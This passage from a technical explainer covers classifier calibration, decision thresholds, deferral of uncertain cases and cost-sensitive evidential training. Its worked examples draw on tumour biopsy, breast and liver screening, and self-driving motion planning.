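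The standard breakdown of a classifier's error has two parts, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic part consists of miscalibration and grouping loss, and recalibration addresses only the miscalibration.

Grouping does most harm when a group's average risk is close to the threshold. Write σ² for the grouping loss and d for the distance between the group's average risk and t*. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the regret from grouping is at most

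½ × (C_FP + C_FN) × (√(σ² + d²) − d).

In the example, σ is 0.03 and d is about 0.02, so the limit is 0.41, and the actual regret is 0.25. If the group's average risk were exactly at the threshold, the limit would rise to 0.77. If half the group had a risk of 30% and half 36%, σ would still be 0.03, but the limit would fall to 0.04. The actual regret would be zero, because everyone in that group should have a biopsy.

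One remedy is to correct the scores separately for different kinds of patient. Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose dividing the cases into regions with similar inputs and using the observed rate in each region. A stricter version, multicalibration, requires the scores to be calibrated within many overlapping subgroups at once. These corrections need a lot of data. A subgroup of 200 patients with a 2% risk will contain about four cancers, too few to show which side of the threshold the subgroup belongs on. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, consider multicalibration's data requirements impractical in common cases, such as classifiers with moderately many classes.

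### Expected calibration error and decision loss

Researchers usually report miscalibration as the expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between the score and the true rate, |p − c(p)|. ECE ignores the threshold, so it can rank classifiers in the wrong order for a particular decision. A classifier that scores every patient at 30% when 10% have cancer has an ECE of 0.20 but causes no regret in the tumour example. One that scores every patient at 1% when 4% have cancer has an ECE of 0.03 but causes a regret of 1.04.

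ECE is also hard to measure. A classifier may give nearly every patient a slightly different score, so researchers sort the scores into bins and compare the average score with the average outcome in each bin, but the result can depend heavily on the bins. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give an example with two equally common kinds of case, one always negative and the other always positive. A model that scores both at 50% is perfectly calibrated. If the first score falls to 49.9% and the second rises to 50.1%, the ECE jumps from zero to almost 0.5, because all cases with the same score now have the same outcome. Binning the altered scores can give an ECE of either zero or almost 0.5, depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

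Gopalan and Hu describe an alternative called calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024. Take any decision whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and compare two agents who see the same scores. One acts on the scores as if they were true probabilities, and the other knows the true rate behind each score. The difference in their average payoffs is the regret from miscalibration. Calibration decision loss is the largest such regret over all possible decisions. It is related to ECE by

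ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE.

With an ECE of 0.05, the worst regret could therefore be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.10. Gopalan and Hu show that classifiers can come close to both ends. At the upper end, a model gives every case 50% when the true rate is 55%. If an agent earns 1 for naming the right outcome and answers "no" at 50%, it is right 45% of the time instead of 55%. At the lower end, a model overstates every risk by five percentage points, with scores spread evenly from 5% to 100%. Wherever the threshold is, the error changes the action in only about one case in 20, and the true rate in those cases is close to the threshold, so the wrong action adds little to the loss.

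These limits apply to payoffs between 0 and 1 and must be scaled up for larger losses. For a clinic whose losses run from 0 to 50, a calibration decision loss of 0.01 means regret can be as high as 0.5 per patient.

A clinic with settled costs can estimate the regret at its own threshold, so it doesn't need the worst case over all decisions. Calibration decision loss is more useful to a developer whose customers have different costs. However, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that no finite sample is enough to estimate it in general. The paper makes the problem manageable by letting the better-informed agent correct the scores only in ways that preserve their order, so that a patient who scored higher than another before the correction never scores lower after it.

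Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether these distinctions matter in practice, using six pretrained language models, 14 hate-speech datasets and 11 thresholds from 1% to 99%. Their estimate of regret at the chosen threshold accounted for 88% of the variation in how much a standard recalibration method improved decisions. ECE predicted the improvement very poorly, because a model can be badly calibrated in a range where no decision depends on it. That explanation is not specific to text, although classifying text is very different from reading scans.

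### Recalibrating the scores or moving the threshold

A neural network usually produces its scores by rescaling the outputs of its last layer so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Hullman and colleagues point out that this rescaling does not ensure that the scores match observed frequencies. Engineers can correct the scores afterwards with labelled cases that the network did not train on.

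Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, this is the same as dividing the logarithm of the odds by the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 50%, and one below 1 moves scores towards 0% or 100%. Engineers choose the temperature that makes the corrected scores best fit the labelled cases. In the tumour example, a temperature of 1.45 would turn a score of 1% into 4% and a score of 10% into 18%.

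Temperature scaling works well when new cases resemble the labelled ones. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that the method reduced the ECE of a common image classifier from 4.16% to 1.14% on a standard set of small photographs. But it adjusts only one number, the temperature. If cases the classifier scores at 1% are actually positive 4% of the time, while its 10% scores are correct, no temperature can fix the first score without making the second wrong.

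Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces the scores with observed rates, requiring only that a higher score never gets a lower rate. Where the observed rate falls as the score rises, it merges neighbouring groups until the rate no longer falls. Suppose a clinic has labelled data on 1,000 patients at each of four scores.

| Original score | Cancers per 1,000 patients | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
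| 1% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 40 | 3.5% |
| 3% | 30 | 3.5% |
| 5% | 60 | 6% |

The patients scored at 2% had a higher cancer rate than those scored at 3%, so the method pools the two groups and assigns both the average rate of 3.5%. It can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs enough positive cases at every score level, whereas temperature scaling uses all the data to set one number.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, isotonic regression performs nearly as well as the best order-preserving correction for every decision with bounded losses at once. In the hate-speech experiments by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, it improved decisions more than the four other recalibration methods they tried and ran at least ten times faster. Larger gains came from methods that used the text as well as the score, which can reduce grouping loss. The slowest of these took about ten million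 times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

A clinic can also leave the scores alone and move the threshold. If a higher score always means at least as high a risk, Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that moving the threshold removes just as much regret as recalibration. The clinic finds the original score at which the true rate reaches t* and biopsies patients who score above it. In the temperature example, where a score of 1% means a true risk of 4%, a true risk of 1/51 (about 2%) corresponds to an original score of about 0.34%. A threshold of 0.34% on the original scores therefore leads to the same decisions as a threshold of 2% on the corrected ones.

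Moving the threshold takes as much data as recalibration, because the clinic needs to know the true rates either way. But with corrected scores, a second clinic can apply a threshold based on its own losses, and a doctor can tell a patient the risk. A threshold of 0.34% is right only for this classifier, at this clinic, with these losses. Researchers made this kind of local correction when they reset the threshold of Google's breast-screening system for new hospitals.

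### When doctors disagree about the diagnosis

Recalibration assumes that the labels are correct, but many medical labels are opinions, often the majority view of several doctors. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo et al., 2026) shows that a classifier recalibrated on majority labels is too confident. If seven doctors in ten call a lesion benign, the record contains only "benign", and temperature scaling uses that label as if it were certain. The fitted temperature is therefore lower than it would be if the fit accounted for the disagreement.

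In a small artificial dataset where one group of cases had a 70/30 split, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against majority labels, but raised it from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against the full range of opinion. An engineer who checked only the majority labels would have concluded that temperature scaling had worked.

Tao and colleagues also tested classifiers on photographs of eight skin conditions. The dataset doesn't include multiple doctors' opinions on each image, so they simulated nine dermatologists who agreed with the recorded diagnosis about 75% of the time. For one network, temperature scaling on majority labels reduced the ECE from 25.9% to 18.7%, while isotonic regression on all nine opinions reduced it to 1.8%. A more flexible correction fitted to the majority labels did slightly worse than temperature scaling, so the problem was the labels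 rather than the method. The simulated doctors disagreed equally often about easy and difficult images of the same condition, which real doctors would not do, so it is uncertain how large the improvement would be in a real clinic.

Temperature scaling with one randomly chosen opinion per image worked almost as well as with all nine, leaving an ECE of 10.1% compared with 9.8%. A hospital could therefore keep a single doctor's reading for each image, provided it picked the doctor at random and didn't replace the reading with a consensus.

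Majority labels are especially unsuitable for low thresholds. A lesion that three of nine doctors consider malignant is labelled benign, although a clinic with a 2% threshold would probably want to biopsy it. But the share of doctors who suspect cancer is not the probability of cancer. Biopsy results are a better basis for recalibration, but discharged patients don't have them. Unless the clinic follows those patients up, its labels will be least reliable for the lowest scores, where underestimates raise the loss most.

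### When the patients or images change

A correction that works at one hospital may not work at another. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, using one large collection of chest X-rays, and tested them on a collection from a different hospital system. The researchers set the temperatures on 202 images from the first collection and applied them unchanged to the second.

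Temperature scaling hardly changed the ECE at the new hospital. For one network's scores for fluid around the lungs, the ECE was 0.181 before and after. Average confidence in wrong predictions rose for both networks and both conditions, in that case from 72% to 76%. The researchers present this rise as a hidden danger of temperature scaling, but part of it is automatic, because all four temperatures were below 1 and any such temperature makes every prediction more confident. The lack of improvement in calibration is more informative. The temperatures were fitted on only 202 images, so they may not have been very accurate even for the first hospital.

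A modest temperature can reverse a decision. One fitted temperature, 0.805, would turn a score of 4% into 1.9%. In the tumour example, that moves a patient from just above the threshold to just below it, so the patient is discharged instead of having a biopsy.

The networks also became worse at ranking patients. The chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scored higher than one without it fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression cannot fix this, because neither can reverse the order of two patients. The network that was better at detecting a collapsed lung on the first collection did worse than the other network on the second.

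The same weakness appears in satellite image classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperature scaling to clear images. On cloudy ones, one model's ECE was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it.

The right repair depends on what has changed. If the disease has become more or less common but looks the same on a scan, the correction for prevalence described earlier applies. If the mix of patients has changed but a given scan still implies the same risk, engineers can give more weight to the labelled cases that resemble the new patients. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that this works only if the original data cover the kinds of case found in the new setting. A new scanner or thick fog may fit neither description, and then the dependable course is to recalibrate on labelled cases collected from the new setting. None of these repairs accounts for an attacker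 who chooses the change to mislead the classifier.

### Class uncertainty in motion planning

A self-driving car's planner has to forecast where other road users will be over the next few seconds and how far they might stray from that forecast. If the forecast allows for too little uncertainty, the car may pass too close to someone, while too much may make it hold back for no reason. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in simulated driving on nuPlan, a large public benchmark for planning software.

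They compared three forecasting programs, two of which had almost the same design. Trajectron++ uses the past movements of each road user. HAICU also uses class probabilities, so it can account for an object being, say, 70% likely to be a cyclist and 30% likely to be a pedestrian. The third program was a baseline that assumed everyone would keep the same speed and direction, with a small fixed uncertainty. Uber's software in Tempe did not use class probabilities and predicted Elaine Herzberg's path from one label at a time.

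All three supplied forecasts to the same planner. The planner draws an ellipse around each predicted position, sized to contain the other road user with a chosen probability. It then enlarges the ellipse to allow for the vehicles' size and looks for a path that stays outside it. A more uncertain forecast gives the car a larger area to avoid.

The simulation was closed-loop, meaning the car moved as the planner directed and other road users reacted, so an early mistake could affect everything that followed. In the table, the overall score is the benchmark's measure of driving quality, and higher is better. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if everyone kept their current speed and direction.

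| Measure | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, forecasting 3 seconds ahead | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Overall score, forecasting 8 seconds ahead | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Progress relative to an expert driver, 8 seconds | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision, 8 seconds | 2.5 s | 1.2 s | 1.7 s |

The overall scores have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06. HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ at eight seconds is therefore clear, but its lead over the constant-speed baseline could be due to chance.

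Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's advantage to better calibration, which they trace to its use of class uncertainty. Their results support this only in part. The nuPlan data contain no class probabilities, so HAICU ran without the input that distinguishes it from Trajectron++. Any benefit from class uncertainty must have come from training on a different dataset that includes those probabilities. Both programs also had an ECE of 0.13 at eight seconds.

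HAICU gave higher probability to what happened than Trajectron++ did, with an average negative log-likelihood of 1.95 compared with 3.29 (lower is better). But the constant-speed baseline scored 1,720 and still led to better driving than Trajectron++. One reason may be that many nuPlan road users travel at a nearly constant speed. The baseline's predicted positions eight seconds ahead were the most accurate of the three.

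A second experiment tested calibration more directly. The researchers multiplied the variances and covariances in each forecast by a factor between a quarter and five, but did not change the predicted positions. A factor of a quarter halves the width of the ellipse, and a factor of four doubles it. The overall scores were as follows.

| Factor | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
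| HAICU | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Making the forecasts more certain changed the scores by no more than chance might, whereas multiplying the variances by three or more generally lowered them. Shah and colleagues conclude that HAICU's original forecasts were too cautious. With HAICU, cutting the variances to a quarter raised the overall score slightly and progress from 0.60 to 0.70, but it also shortened the time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. A carmaker that considers a collision 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop might reject that trade-off.

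No factor raised Trajectron++ above 0.58. Changing the factor, much like changing a temperature, adjusts how certain the forecast is without adding information about the road. In one scene that Shah and colleagues illustrate, Trajectron++ failed to predict that a vehicle behind the car might turn right. Its ellipses were in the wrong place, and resizing them could not make them follow the turn.

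## Deferring uncertain cases and training with error costs

Deferral means passing a case to a person, another test or a safe fallback instead of acting on the classifier's output. For example, a clinic that is unsure about a lesion can ask another radiologist to look, or order another test, before choosing between biopsy and discharge. Deferral takes time and money, so it enters the loss matrix as a third action, and the clinic still chooses whichever action has the lowest expected loss.

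### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow introduced the option of declining to classify in 1957, in work on character recognition. Suppose that deferring a case costs r and always settles it, so that the clinic then takes the right action. Deferral is best when r is smaller than the expected losses of both discharge, p × C_FN, and biopsy, (1 − p) × C_FP, which means

r / C_FN < p < 1 − r / C_FP.

If a second reading in the tumour example costs 0.3 times as much as a needless biopsy, the lower limit is 0.3 / 50 = 0.6% and the upper limit is 1 − 0.3 = 70%.

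| Probability of cancer | Loss from discharge | Loss from biopsy | Loss from second reading | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.30 | Discharge |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.30 | Second reading |
| 4% | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.30 | Second reading |
| 50% | 25.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Second reading |
| 80% | 40.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Biopsy |

The 2% threshold between discharge and biopsy no longer applies, because patients on both sides of it now get a second reading. It would apply again if a second reading cost more than 50/51, or about 0.98, because deferral would then never have the lowest expected cost. If both errors cost 1, the rule simplifies to deferring whenever the most probable class has a probability below 1 − r. With r at 0.3, the clinic would defer patients whose risk of cancer is between 30% and 70%, and would discharge a patient with a 20% risk without a second reading.

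Real second readers make mistakes. Suppose the reader misses one cancer in ten and sends one healthy patient in 20 to biopsy, regardless of the classifier's score. Deferral then has an expected loss of 0.3 + 0.1 × 50 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p), and the deferral band shrinks to between about 0.8% and 11%. The lower limit hardly moves, but the upper limit falls steeply because the reader clears some patients who have cancer. At a risk of 20%, the expected loss from these missed cancers is greater than the saving from fewer needless biopsies.

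Deferral also protects the clinic from some wrong probabilities. If a group scores 1% when 4% have cancer, discharging it leads to a loss of 2.00 per patient. With deferral, the clinic sends that group for a second reading instead, at a loss of 0.30. A group that scores 0.5% when 4% have cancer still goes home at a loss of 2.00, which is a regret of 1.70 relative to a second reading. The scores that most need checking are therefore those around 0.6%, where positive cases are even rarer than at 2%. An attacker who wants the clinic to miss a tumour must also push its score lower than without deferral.

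### Coverage and selective risk

A classifier that can defer is called a selective classifier. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides itself, and its selective risk is the average loss over those cases. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the rule for deferring becomes stricter or looser.

Suppose 1,000 patients receive calibrated scores, with 500 at 0.2%, 300 at 1%, 150 at 4% and 50 at 80%. If the classifier decides every case by expected loss, the average losses in those groups are 0.10, 0.50, 0.96 and 0.20. The clinic can defer the groups in order, starting with the highest average loss.

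| Scores the classifier decides itself | Coverage | Selective risk | Average loss, including second readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| 0.2%, 1% and 80% | 85% | 0.247 | 0.255 |
| 0.2% and 80% | 55% | 0.109 | 0.195 |
| 0.2% only | 50% | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| None | 0% | – | 0.300 |

Selective risk falls as coverage falls, so a developer can always lower it by deferring more patients. The average loss over all patients is lowest at 55% coverage, where the clinic defers patients with estimated probabilities between 0.6% and 70%, as Chow's rule requires.

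Many selective classifiers rank cases by the probability of the most likely class and defer the lowest. That order is wrong when the two errors have different losses. It would defer the 50 patients at 80% first, because the classifier is 99.8%, 99% or 96% confident about everyone else. Deferring them raises the average loss from 0.354 to 0.359, because biopsying them immediately has a lower expected loss than a second reading. Deferring the 150 patients at 4% instead lowers the average loss to 0.255.

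### What limits a selective classifier

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure selective classifiers against an ideal that defers every wrong answer before any right one. Under this ideal, a classifier that is 90% accurate on all cases would make no errors at 90% coverage and be 94.7% accurate at 95% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall of real classifiers to five sources.

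Errors in systems that defer uncertain cases can have several sources. One is noise in the data, or aleatoric uncertainty. Another is a model too simple to learn the best rule. A model may also rank its answers badly, giving more confidence to some wrong answers than to right ones. The remaining sources are the small samples engineers use to set and test the cut-off for deferral, and practical problems such as incomplete training or a change in the data.

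Noise can be the main cause of the gap between a model's curve and the ideal one. Rabanser and Papernot measured the area of this gap for Google's Gemma 3 language model on a large set of multiple-choice questions. The area was 0.107 for all questions, 0.018 for the easiest quarter and 0.316 for the noisiest quarter. Using a version three times as large reduced the overall area only to 0.082.

Recalibration does little to improve ranking. On a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved the expected calibration error but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because the networks disagree about hard images and the average reorders them. The shortfall grew when the test images came from different conditions, including tissue slides from another hospital system. Deferral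 is therefore less reliable in unfamiliar settings, where a clinic would most want to use it.

These results count every error equally, and Rabanser and Papernot leave unequal costs to later work. In the tumour example, the hardest cases have scores near 2%, in the middle of the ranking, so recalibration can change which patients are hardest even if it keeps them in the same order. A temperature of 1.45 turns a score of 1% into 4% and a score of 4% into 10%. Before the correction, the patients at 4% had the higher expected loss (0.96 against 0.50). Afterwards, the patients who started at 1% have the higher expected loss (0.96 against 0.90). A clinic that can give second readings to only one group would therefore choose a different group after the correction.

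### Deferral in breast and liver screening

Verboom and colleagues tested deferral on 41,469 mammograms from 15,522 women in the Dutch screening programme, taken between 2003 and 2018. According to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading*, their model gave each examination a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. When uncertainty was low, the model alone determined whether the woman was recalled. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images, as they do now.

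RSNA News' *AI improves mammogram interpretation* reports that the model decided 38% of the examinations by itself. The mixed system recalled 23.6 women and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women screened, while having two radiologists read every examination led to 23.9 recalls and 6.7 cancers found per 1,000. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* adds that the uncertainty measure separated easy examinations from hard ones. The chance that the model scored a randomly chosen woman with cancer above one without cancer was 96% for examinations where the model was certain and 87% for the rest.

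If a miss is weighted 50 and a false recall 1, finding 0.1 fewer cancers per 1,000 women adds 5 to the loss, and the drop in false recalls subtracts 0.2. The system also saves 380 double readings, so it lowers the total loss if a double reading is weighted more than about an eightieth as much as a false recall, which seems likely. But 0.1 per 1,000 is about four women in the whole dataset, so chance could easily account for the difference or hide a larger one.

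The study reused old examinations, so the radiologists had read them without knowing that a model had already removed the easy ones. A radiologist who sees only doubtful images may recall more women or spend longer on each image. Verboom told RSNA News that a prospective trial should measure how much reading time the system would save.

The Swedish MASAI trial gives stronger evidence for a more cautious design, in which at least one radiologist still reads every image. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it. This result met the trial's standard for noninferiority, but the interval includes increases of up to 18%. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish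 trial finds* notes that the trial used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

Because a missed diagnosis does so much more harm than a false alarm, a clinic should give most of its second readings to patients the classifier would clear. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways of dividing liver-cancer screening between radiologists and two AI models. In the most successful one, radiologists checked the images in which one model found no lesion and those for which the other advised no recall. The workload fell by 54.5%, and by the study's standard, sensitivity was no worse than under the original procedure.

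In November 2026, England started a much larger study of AI in breast screening. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the study will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### When a car should look again

A car travelling at 20 metres per second can't wait for a second opinion. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was a form of deferral to an operator who was not watching the road. A better fallback is to slow down, which gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance. Suppose that slowing down has a loss of 0.05 in the pedestrian example and leaves enough time to determine whether a pedestrian is there before the car would have to brake hard. Chow's rule then favours slowing down whenever the probability of a pedestrian is between 0.005% and 95%. Closer to the possible pedestrian, slowing down no longer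 leaves enough time to find out, so the car has to brake hard or drive on.

Looking again is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the car does or how the clinician acts. For a patient with a 4% probability of disease, the best immediate action has an expected loss of 0.96. Settling the diagnosis removes that loss, so the information is worth 0.96. For a patient with a 0.2% probability, the information is worth 0.10, which is less than the loss assigned to a second reading.

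*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a car that can query a large vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, on a remote server. The remote model recognises more objects than the car's own detector but takes time to answer, so the car must decide whether to query it.

1. The onboard software detects objects and estimates how far off each position might be. It enlarges each obstacle to allow for the error and plans a path around all of them. The planner gives this path a cost, which rises with departures from the intended route, hard steering or acceleration, and abrupt changes in control.
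2. The software draws many plausible versions of the scene, moving the obstacles within their estimated errors, and plans a new path for each version.
3. For each version, it calculates how much cheaper the new path is than the cautious one, as a share of the cautious path's cost. The average over all versions is the expected planning gain.
4. The car sends a query if the gain, minus penalties for the use of the server and for the delay, exceeds a set threshold, and if the answer should arrive before the car reaches the first obstacle that could affect its decision.

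Suppose the cautious path has a cost of 10. If half of the versions allow a path with a cost of 6 and the rest change nothing, the expected planning gain is 20%. An unclear object on the far pavement may not affect any path, in which case the gain is zero however uncertain the detector is. The remote model's answer only changes the route that the planner tries to follow. The onboard software checks that the new route is feasible and keeps control of the steering and brakes.

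Chen and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, against a car that never asked for help and one that asked at fixed intervals. They placed traffic cones, a barrier and a bin, all unfamiliar to the onboard detector, on a route of about 110 metres. At a target speed of 6 metres per second, the car using the new method asked for help twice and finished in 22.4 seconds, while the car that asked every 5 seconds did so four times and took 24.1 seconds. Changing the interval to 5.5 seconds cut the fixed-interval car's time to 23.5 seconds, so part of the new method's advantage depended on when the fixed requests happened to fall.

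A second test used a lower speed and 30 random runs for each number of unfamiliar objects. The table gives average finish times in seconds for successful runs.

| Unfamiliar objects | No queries | Fixed intervals | Expected planning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| 1 | 48.1 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 47.6 | 45.4 |

The method was slightly slower than fixed intervals with zero or one unfamiliar object, and faster with two. It succeeded in nearly all runs, while the other methods crashed or got stuck more often as objects were added. At a simulated crossroads, it asked for help while following a slow truck, received a route for overtaking, and finished in 17.3 seconds instead of 23.4.

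These are mainly gains in efficiency. The planner starts from a cautious scene, so new information will mostly show that the road is clearer than assumed. If a version of the scene contains a hazard worse than the cautious plan allowed for, the new path has a higher planning cost and the gain for that version is negative. This lowers the average gain, even though a warning about such a hazard would be especially valuable. Objects that the detector misses appear in no version of the scene. In the test set, the onboard detector flagged as uncertain only 61% of the unfamiliar objects it detected. Chen and colleagues also assume that an answer that arrives in time is better than the car's own judgement, and they did not test the system against an attacker.

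### Costs in the training objective

Elkan advised training a classifier on the data as given and bringing in the costs afterwards. Cost-sensitive training instead includes them in the objective that the network minimises. A small network can't learn every distinction equally well, and including the costs trains it to favour the ones that matter. But its outputs may no longer estimate how likely each class is, and it needs more training if the costs change.

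*Misclassification Risk and Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Classifiers* (Sensoy, Saleki et al., 2021) combines cost-sensitive training with evidential deep learning, in which a network estimates how much evidence it has for each class as well as the class probabilities. An ordinary network rescales its raw outputs into probabilities, which hides any difference between a familiar image and a strange one. The evidential network instead converts each raw output into a positive number, the evidence count for that class.

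Adding 1 to each count gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. Write c_k for the evidence for class k, α_k for c_k + 1, and α₀ for the sum of the α_k. Then

average probability of class k = α_k / α₀,

variance = α_k × (α₀ − α_k) / (α₀² × (α₀ + 1)).

With evidence of 1 for "malignant" and 47 for "benign", the average probability of cancer is 2/50, or 4%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Evidence of 19 and 479 also gives 4%, but the standard deviation is only 0.9 points. With no evidence, the probability is 50%. A clinic that applied the 2% threshold to these probabilities would need benign evidence of at least 49 before it discharged anyone, so weak evidence would lead to a biopsy by default.

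The training objective has terms for accuracy, for misleading evidence and for cost. If the true class of a training image is y, the accuracy term is ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y), where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. It falls as the correct class gains evidence relative to the others. Another term penalises evidence for wrong classes and so pushes the network towards "I don't know" when it can't find the right answer. The cost term is

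κ × Σ R_yi × (c_i + γ_i),

where the sum runs over the classes i, R_yi is the cost of labelling an image of class y as class i, and κ sets the weight of the whole term. Evidence for a costly mistake therefore adds more to the objective than evidence for a cheap one. Sensoy and colleagues left out a division by the total evidence, because with it the network could reduce its expected cost by inventing evidence for cheap labels.

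The γ_i replace the 1 that the network otherwise adds to each count. They still add up to the number of classes, but the network learns how to divide this total for each image and gives more to labels that would do less harm if wrong. In the tumour example, that label is "malignant", and the next table shows the effect of giving it 1.8 of the two prior counts.

| Evidence for malignant | Evidence for benign | Probability of malignant, equal priors | Probability of malignant, learned priors |
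|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 2 | 40% | 56% |
| 1 | 47 | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| 19 | 479 | 4.0% | 4.2% |

The learned priors change the most probable label only in the second row, where the evidence is weak. Sensoy and colleagues call the resulting figures pignistic probabilities, the probabilities with which a rational agent would choose each option. These figures already include the costs, so a clinic that also applied its 2% threshold to them would count the costs twice.

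If the clinic acted on the most probable label instead, it would discharge the lesion in the last row. The expected-loss rule recommends a biopsy at 4%, regardless of how strong the evidence for that figure is. Two prior counts can't outweigh 479, so the priors help when the network lacks evidence but not when it has good evidence of a small but serious risk. The cost term may reduce the benign count during training, but the label may not change at the right threshold.

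### Lower costs on small images

Sensoy and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), using made-up costs. For digits, the cost was the square of the difference if the reading was too high and the difference itself if it was too low, so mistaking a 1 for a 7 had a cost of 36 and the reverse had a cost of 6. They applied the same formula to the clothing categories. For the photographs, the cost was 1 for confusing two animals or two vehicles, 10 for labelling an animal as a vehicle, and 50 for labelling a vehicle as an animal. The average misclassification costs were as follows.

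| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.16 | 8.42 | 5.8 |
| Cost-sensitive | 5.9 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Evidential, without costs | 11.0 | 10.04 | 6.1 |
| Evidential, with costs | 3.44 | 3.48 | 3.54 |

The MNIST figures must be averages per error, not per image, because the standard network was 99% accurate and no error could cost more than 81, so its average cost per image was at most 0.81. Multiplying the figures by the error rates gives a cost per image of about 0.11 for standard training and 0.02 for the new method. Accuracy also rose, from 99.0% to 99.3% on MNIST and from 73.0% to 75.0% on CIFAR-10.

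The new network's uncertainty was also a better indicator of its errors, and deferral relies on this. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one 85% of the time, compared with 71% for standard training.

In *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification*, Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) extended the method by training the evidence first, freezing that part of the network, and then training only the priors. This gave the lowest costs, 2.92 on MNIST and 2.58 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.37 and 3.07 when they trained everything together. Joint training can make the network too confident in labels with low error costs. With the evidence frozen, a user whose costs change also has to retrain only the priors. Another version, trained by trial and error using only the cost of each decision it made, performed almost as well.

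In the 2024 experiments, standard training gave a misclassification cost of 11.39 on CIFAR-10, about twice the 2021 figure. The cost matrix was the same and the accuracy was similar, so details of the set-up evidently affect these costs a great deal. Both studies used a small, old network design that misclassified about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 photographs. A more modern network that Sensoy and colleagues fine-tuned in 2024 misclassified only about 5%, but they did not test the cost method on it. The method may reduce costs less on a stronger network, because such a network makes fewer errors.

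The comparisons also leave out Elkan's simpler method of applying the costs to an ordinary network's probabilities. So the results show that this way of training with costs is better than ignoring them or using the other cost-sensitive methods tested, but not that it is better than setting the right threshold on those probabilities.

### What an evidence count means

The size of an evidence count depends partly on the penalty that the designers chose. Sensoy and colleagues point out that, without a penalty, the network may produce high counts merely to fit the labels better. Despite their name, the counts also don't tally similar cases. A tally would double if the network saw every training image twice, but doubling the data doubles every term of the training objective and leaves the best counts unchanged. A standard deviation calculated from an evidence count therefore isn't a measured margin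 of error.

Low counts are also ambiguous because they can mean either that the scan can't distinguish the classes or that the network hasn't seen similar cases. Suppose that a certain kind of lesion is malignant exactly half the time and that nothing in the scan separates malignant cases from benign ones. Training on each label penalises the evidence for the other, so minimising the 2021 objective without its cost term gives a count of only about 0.3 for each class, even if the network has seen a million such lesions. A kind of lesion it has never seen should also get low counts. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, report that researchers mostly treat the uncertainty indicated by low counts as epistemic. For the first kind of lesion, however, it is aleatoric. A more experienced reader might be able to classify the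 unfamiliar kind from the scan, but not the first kind.

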